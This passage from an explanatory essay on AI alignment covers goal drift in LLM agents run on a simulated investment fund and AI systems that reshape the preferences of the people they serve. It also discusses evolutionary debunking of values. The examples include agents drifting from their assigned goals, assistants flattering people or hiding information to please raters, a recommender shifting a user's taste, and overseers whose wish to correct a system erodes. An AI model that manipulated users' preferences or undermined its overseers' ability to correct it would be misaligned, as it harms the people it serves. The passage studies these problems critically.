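Developers also give models goals in words, and a model's weights stay constant while it pursues them. In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) had four models from 2024 manage an imaginary investment fund. They first instructed each model either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. For 30 simulated quarters, news reports and emails from fictional colleagues then pressed the model towards the other goal, but never ordered it to switch.

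Arike and colleagues measured drift as the fall in the share of the budget invested in suitable companies. If a model invests 80% in suitable companies without pressure and 60% under pressure, its drift is 0.2. When the instructions merely stated the goal, drift ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 in models told to maximise profits, and from 0.25 to 0.37 in models told to minimise emissions. Drift was much lower when the instructions added that this was the model's only goal. With that addition, the best performer, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) in the hardest version of the task.

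In another version, models had to pursue profits temporarily so that they could reduce emissions later. The longer they pursued profits, the worse they were at switching back. Arike and colleagues found that drift went together with a growing tendency to continue whatever pattern the preceding text contained. A model that has read a long record of buying oil shares may therefore buy more of them without having come to value profit, unlike the man who took up running to lose weight and came to enjoy it for its own sake.

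Newer models do better under direct pressure. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) reports that recent models stick to their goal in a similar simulation even when pressed to abandon it. But if they take over from a weaker model that has already drifted, they often continue its behavior. A model's general tendency to prioritize its original instructions over later ones did not reliably predict whether it would drift.

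Bostrom's argument predicts different behavior from an agent whose final goal is the assigned one. An agent that wanted profits for their own sake would have reason to undo unprofitable trades, whoever had made them. The newer models may have treated the goal as one piece of text among others, or may have taken the earlier trades as evidence of what the fund's managers really wanted. Telling the models that a faulty program made the trades would help to separate these explanations, because only a model that had been trying to follow the managers' wishes would then have a new reason to change course.

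## What to aim AI systems at when human preferences change

Even if developers could give an AI system a goal that never changed, they would still have to choose the goal. The usual proposal is that the system should do what people want. But people's wants are only moderately stable over the years, and a system that someone uses every day may help change what that person wants.

With standard methods, developers infer what a person wants from her choices. They commonly assume that she picks an option c with a probability proportional to

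exp(β × U(c))

where U(c) is the option's expected utility to her and β measures how reliably she picks the better option. As Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) explain in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, β = 0 describes someone who chooses at random, and a very large β someone who always chooses what is best for her. Suppose β is 1, and one film is worth 5 to her and another 4. She will then pick the first film about 73% of the time. A developer can also reason in the other direction, from the 73% to the one-point difference.

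This inference assumes that U stays the same while the developer collects the choices. If a viewer picks the first film 73% of the time in January and 27% in June, the average is 50%. A function fitted to both months would describe her as indifferent between the films, though she was not indifferent in either month.

Deciding which of a person's preferences an AI system should aim to satisfy is harder when the system's actions affect those preferences. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) imagine Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. She later asks it to order fast food. An assistant trained to maximise her satisfaction might have learned that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up content, but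 this outcome would have horrified her when she gave the original instruction.

### Making taste part of what a system can change

In the usual mathematical model, an action a takes the world from state s to a new state s′, and one reward function R(s, a, s′) scores the result. Carroll and colleagues add a variable θ for the person's state of mind, with a separate reward function R_θ for each value of θ. The system's action now affects both the world and the person, and T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that they end up in states s′ and θ′.

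Here, a person's "reward function" is a record of how she would score the system's actions if asked, which is different from what the term means in theories of the brain. It can therefore change with her beliefs or her mood as well as with her values. Carroll and colleagues doubt that someone who refuses a second breakfast because she is full has really changed her reward function, but their model leaves open which changes should count.

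Suppose a recommender shows Nadia two videos, one after the other. She starts out preferring documentaries, but a single gossip clip is enough to give her a lasting taste for gossip. Her scores are:

| | Documentary | Gossip clip |
|---|---|---|
| Original taste | 5 | 2 |
| Shifted taste | 1 | 9 |

The recommender can leave her taste alone by showing two documentaries, or shift it by showing two gossip clips. Which policy is better depends on which of her preferences do the scoring:

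| Scored by | Two documentaries | Two gossip clips |
|---|---|---|
| Her initial preferences | 5 + 5 = 10 | 2 + 2 = 4 |
| Her current preferences at each step | 5 + 5 = 10 | 2 + 9 = 11 |
| Her final preferences | 5 + 5 = 10 | 9 + 9 = 18 |

By her initial preferences, the recommender should leave her alone. By her current or final preferences, it should shift her taste.

Treating Nadia's taste as one more feature of the world does not let us avoid the choice. A single function of the video and her taste would cover the whole table, much as one utility function covered tea on Monday and coffee on Tuesday. Carroll and colleagues prove that once we have decided how to score a whole sequence of events, an ordinary model with one unchanging reward function can always give the same answers, provided that its states include the full history. But deciding how to score the sequence is the choice we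 face. The simplest version, which scores each video by the taste Nadia has when she sees it, is the second row of the table.

Adding up current scores also assumes that a point means the same before and after a person's tastes change. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a person scores being left alone at 5 and being influenced at 0. Once influenced, she scores them at 25 and 20, so she still prefers to be left alone. But over two steps, leaving her alone earns 5 + 5 = 10, while influencing her once and then leaving her alone earns 0 + 25 = 25. Because influencing her raises all her scores, a system maximizing the total will do it, even though she objects both before and after.

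### What common training practices reward

Recommender systems that use reinforcement learning are usually rewarded for engagement, such as clicks. Users click according to their taste at the time, so this training resembles scoring by current preferences. Over n videos, Nadia's documentaries score 5n and her gossip clips score 2 + 9(n − 1), so the gossip clips lead from the second video on, by a growing margin. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases with two possible tastes and an irreversible shift. If the long-run average score is higher after the shift than it could be without it, a system that maximises current scores over a long enough period will cause the shift.

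A recommender that looked only one video ahead would leave Nadia alone, since 5 is more than 2. But it would also offer clickbait, which wins a click today and loses the user's trust later. A recommender that looks further ahead may avoid clickbait, which was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, a common form of preference optimisation, human raters choose between a chatbot's answers. They judge each answer after reading it, so this training may resemble scoring by final preferences. If so, an answer can win by flattering the rater, sounding authoritative or hiding information. This comparison treats each word as a step, so the rater's opinion can change as she reads. If the whole answer is one step, the training looks more like the short-sighted recommender.

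Developers might also learn a user's reward function once and then train a system to maximise it over many conversations, which means scoring by initial preferences. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a therapy chatbot whose user, Charlie, starts out endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot may encourage these patterns even if Charlie would have come to question them by himself. They call this *lock-in*. If Nadia had already liked gossip when the recommender learned her taste, and had later drifted back to documentaries, scoring by her initial preferences would favour drawing her back to gossip. Learning her taste again every month might not help, because after each month of gossip she would say she wanted gossip.

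These results show what training would reward under simplifying assumptions, not what any product has done to its users. For example, Carroll and colleagues assume that the system can tell a person's state of mind and that everyone's state of mind changes in the same way. Their examples use invented numbers and no human subjects. They point out that clickbait and flattering chatbots are what we would expect if their analysis were correct. But both also have simpler explanations, such as that people already click on clickbait and like flattery, so their preferences need not have changed.

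### Eight objectives and their costs

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer might choose. "Inaction" means the system does nothing, and a person's "natural path" is how her preferences would have changed under inaction.

| Objective | Which preferences do the scoring | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Those she has at each step | Often rewards shifting them |
| Final | Those she ends up with | Rewards shifting them even more |
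| Initial | Those she starts with | Can lock them in, and can still change her |
| Natural shifts | Those she would have had on her natural path | Gives up on improving on that path, and can still change her |
| Constrained real-time | Those she has at each step, but the system must keep her on her natural path | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic | Those she has now, looking one step ahead | Can still reward influence such as clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
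| Privileged | One set that the designer considers correct | The designer has to know which set that is |
| ParetoUD | All those she could come to have | Often permits only inaction |

Even a system that counts only a person's initial preferences can have reason to change that person. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy, but he will hate it once he becomes one. His initial preferences favour an assistant that pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, although he will then score every further step at −10.

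Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, ParetoUD, allows a policy only if it scores at least as well as inaction by every set of preferences the person could come to have. It then selects an allowed policy for which no other allowed policy scores higher by some of these preferences without scoring lower by others. In their example of ParetoUD working well, Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and a teacher. Taylor would see staying stuck as the worst outcome after entering either career, so the system may encourage either one.

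For Nadia the same rule is much more restrictive, and what it allows depends on what counts as inaction. If the recommender shows documentaries by default, the gossip clips fail because her original taste rates them 4 and documentaries 10. If it shows gossip by default, the documentaries fail because her shifted taste rates them 2 and gossip 18. Either way, the rule blocks a switch away from the default. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that inaction is hard to define in practice, as it is here for a recommender that has to show something.

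They also argue that no formula could settle every case, because a formula that uses only people's scores for the options must treat cases with the same scores alike, even when they seem to call for different answers. In one case, a recommender can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy theories. In another, an AI personal trainer can nudge Diana, who is tired and scrolling on the couch, to exercise. Before the intervention, Bob and Diana each score inaction at 10 and the intervention at −100. Afterwards, each scores inaction at −100 and the intervention at 100. Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana but would not want the recommender to convert Bob.

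A defender of formulas could reply that the model leaves out the relevant difference, such as that the conspiracy theories are false. That seems right, but then someone has to decide which differences are relevant and add them to the model. Carroll and colleagues doubt that designers could do this in advance for a system that affects people's hobbies, travel plans and politics.

### Whose preferences count?

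Philosophers have faced the same problem in deciding how a person should choose for her own future. According to Carroll and colleagues, Richard Pettigrew proposed in 2019 that she should use a weighted average of the utility functions of her past, present and future selves. We could apply this to Nadia by giving her original taste a weight of w and her shifted taste a weight of 1 − w. The documentaries are then better if

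10w + 2(1 − w) > 4w + 18(1 − w)

which is true when w is greater than about 0.73. Scoring by initial preferences gives all the weight to the self who starts out, and scoring by final preferences gives it all to the self who remains at the end.

If a designer sets the weights, the designer decides how much Nadia's present self matters, but if Nadia sets them, she may set them differently after her taste has shifted. Carroll and colleagues worry that someone who reconsiders her weights at every decision could make inconsistent plans. They also doubt that a person's weights are separate from her other preferences, since Bob's horror of becoming a conspiracy theorist seems to include a view about how much a happy conspiracy theorist's opinion should count.

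L. A. Paul studies experiences that can change what a person values, such as having a child. Carroll and colleagues attribute to her the view that there is no rational basis for decisions that change the self. If she is right, a woman who asks an assistant whether to have a child cannot get an answer by adding up scores, because the scores before and after the birth come from different standards and there is no way to rank those standards. Paul was not convinced by Pettigrew's weights. Her view matches none of the eight objectives and suggests that the search for the correct one may fail for reasons unrelated to AI.

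In Paul and Cass Sunstein's account, a nudge is legitimate if the person is better off afterwards *by her own judgement*, which resembles scoring by final preferences. Pettigrew objected that manipulation could produce the favourable judgement. He suggested requiring her approval both before and after the nudge, and ParetoUD extends this condition to long series of nudges.

Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) is about people who work towards values they do not yet have. Suppose Omar likes pop music and finds opera dull, but goes to the opera because he wants to learn to love it. We can give him Nadia's numbers, with pop in place of documentaries and opera in place of gossip. Two evenings of opera are worth 4 by his initial taste and two of pop are worth 10, so an assistant that served this taste would talk him out of going. An assistant that served his final taste would encourage him, but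 it would also have turned Nadia into a gossip fan.

Unlike Nadia, Omar wants to change. If becoming an opera lover is itself worth 8 to him, the opera scores 4 + 8 = 12 by his present preferences, which is more than the pop music scores. Nadia would presumably give a negative number to becoming a gossip fan. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can express such preferences only indirectly, and suggest letting reward functions score the change from one reward function to another. This would help with both Omar and Nadia, but a system might also influence people's preferences about changing. A recommender that first persuaded Nadia that it is good to be open to new tastes could then shift her taste with her approval.

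### What a person would want if she were informed

Some changes of preference look like progress because the person has learned something. A designer could ignore what Nadia wants now or later and aim at what she would want if she had all the relevant information and had thought it through. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider this a partial solution. It works for Clare, who stopped going to Mass because she had come to doubt that it would bring her closer to God. If her doubts were mistaken, she would go once she was well informed. It doesn't obviously work for Teresa, who came to care less about closeness to God without changing her mind about Mass. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call such cases genuine value change, and point out that Teresa's new preferences need not be better informed than her old ones. They are especially concerned about people whose preferences have adapted to oppressive or addictive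 surroundings.

This approach still needs something fixed in the person that determines what she would want with full information, and it must give the same result however she receives that information. Suppose one version of Teresa reads the mystics and then the sceptics, and another reads the same books in the opposite order. If they end up wanting different things, there is no single answer to what Teresa would want if informed. De Font-Reaulx's basic value would guarantee a single answer if it existed, because both Teresas would be estimating the same quantity.

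Even if there were a single answer, it would be hard to find. The philosopher Roderick Firth's ideal observer, an earlier version of the idea, was supposed to be omniscient, and no such person exists for us to ask. A system would have to infer informed preferences from what real people do. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a result by Armstrong and Mindermann that behaviour alone can't separate what a person wants from the mistakes she makes in pursuing it. Someone who always picks documentaries may love them and choose well, or hate them and choose as badly as possible. Her choices fit both explanations, and we rule out the second only because we already know something about people.

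### Standards for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems should in general aim to follow standards appropriate to their role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, rather than human preferences. Everyone with a stake in a system should negotiate those standards. They still think it reasonable to maximise a learned reward in narrow tasks such as planning a trip, where people usually know how to trade cost against comfort, but they object to extending this to a system that helps someone with everything for years.

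In some respects developers already work this way. When raters compare a chatbot's answers, they often judge how well each one follows the instructions rather than how much it would improve their lives. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe these as judgements of how good something is of its kind, such as whether a knife is a good knife. Such judgements can stay the same while the rater's tastes change.

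The case of Alice and the fast food shows the proposal's advantage. An assistant that maximises satisfaction has to decide which Alice to satisfy. An assistant that follows a role could have rules for this situation, just as a good financial adviser has rules for a client who wants to break into her pension. It might remind Alice of her earlier instruction, ask whether she has changed her mind, and then do as she says. The rules would also bar it from soothing her worries merely to make her easier to please, no matter which Alice that would make happier.

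People could reasonably disagree about these rules. Some would want the assistant to hold Alice to her first instruction for a day or two, and the idea of a good assistant doesn't determine how long that should last. The proposal is also at an early stage. It settles the hard choice by negotiation instead of by the designer's formula, which is an improvement if the negotiation is fair, but people would still have to decide which kinds of influence to allow.

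Role standards don't require anyone's preferences to stay fixed, but the AI system must not be able to shift the standards in its own favor. If assistants flatter people for ten years, people may come to regard flattery as part of good service, and they would then approve it if the standards were renegotiated. The procedure for revising the standards must therefore remain stable, or at least independent of the AI systems that the standards govern.

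### Does a lasting value deserve to be the target?

Even if some human value were the same in everyone and throughout life, that alone wouldn't make it the right thing to aim an AI system at. The system couldn't shift such a value, and a person's earlier and later selves would agree on it. The liking for sweetness, which withstood six months of an altered diet, comes closer to this than most wants. But Alice asked for help in resisting this sort of want, and no one thinks that her assistant should serve her sugar because her liking for it is harder to change than her resolution to eat well.

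Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, discuss a more general reason for doubt. Suppose you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then discover that someone gave you a pill designed to produce that belief. The belief might still be true, but you no longer have grounds for holding it. *Evolutionary debunking arguments* treat values in the same way:

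1. Natural selection did much to shape some or all of our values.
2. Natural selection favours what leaves more descendants, whether or not it is morally right.
3. So we are not justified in relying on those values.

Some philosophers apply the argument to particular values, such as the desire for retribution or a preference for our own species. Others, including Richard Joyce and Sharon Street, apply it to moral values in general.

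The argument is about where values come from, but it also undermines the idea that a stable value is therefore a good one. If natural selection gave everyone a preference for their own group because it helped our ancestors survive, that would explain why the preference is universal and hard to unlearn, so neither fact would be evidence that it is good. Stability would still be useful to know about, because an AI system that spends years working towards a goal should pursue one that people will still want at the end.

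Dale and Saad describe debunking arguments as extremely controversial. If such an argument applies to every value, it also applies to whatever standard we would use to choose better ones, and developers would have nothing left to aim at. A narrower argument avoids this problem but needs evidence that a particular value evolved for a particular reason, which is hard to find. Moral facts may also depend on our attitudes, as the rules of etiquette do, and no one thinks the history of table manners shows them to be mistaken. But even on that view, people might give up a value on reflection. If they would give up retribution once they understood why they wanted it, a system that aims at informed preferences shouldn't pursue it on their behalf.

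Dale and Saad argue that AI systems should err on the side of revising their values too little in response to such arguments, because a mistaken revision could make almost any powerful system dangerous, while a correct one would not make an otherwise dangerous system safe. They tentatively suggest a parliament of AI systems with different moral outlooks, which could act only when most or all of its members agreed. They propose a toy test in which three copies of GPT-4 are given made-up evidence that evolution explains why people think premature death is bad, and then vote on whether to kill someone in exchange for a slightly larger budget. The parliament would fail the test if all three voted in favour. They admit that favouring inaction has less appeal where inaction is itself dangerous, as in motorway driving.

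A system that rarely revises its values could lock in the ones it started with, so Dale and Saad add that human overseers must be able to correct it. This works only while the overseers still want to correct it. If they use the system every day, it may influence their preferences as the recommender influenced Nadia's, and they may stop seeing anything to correct.
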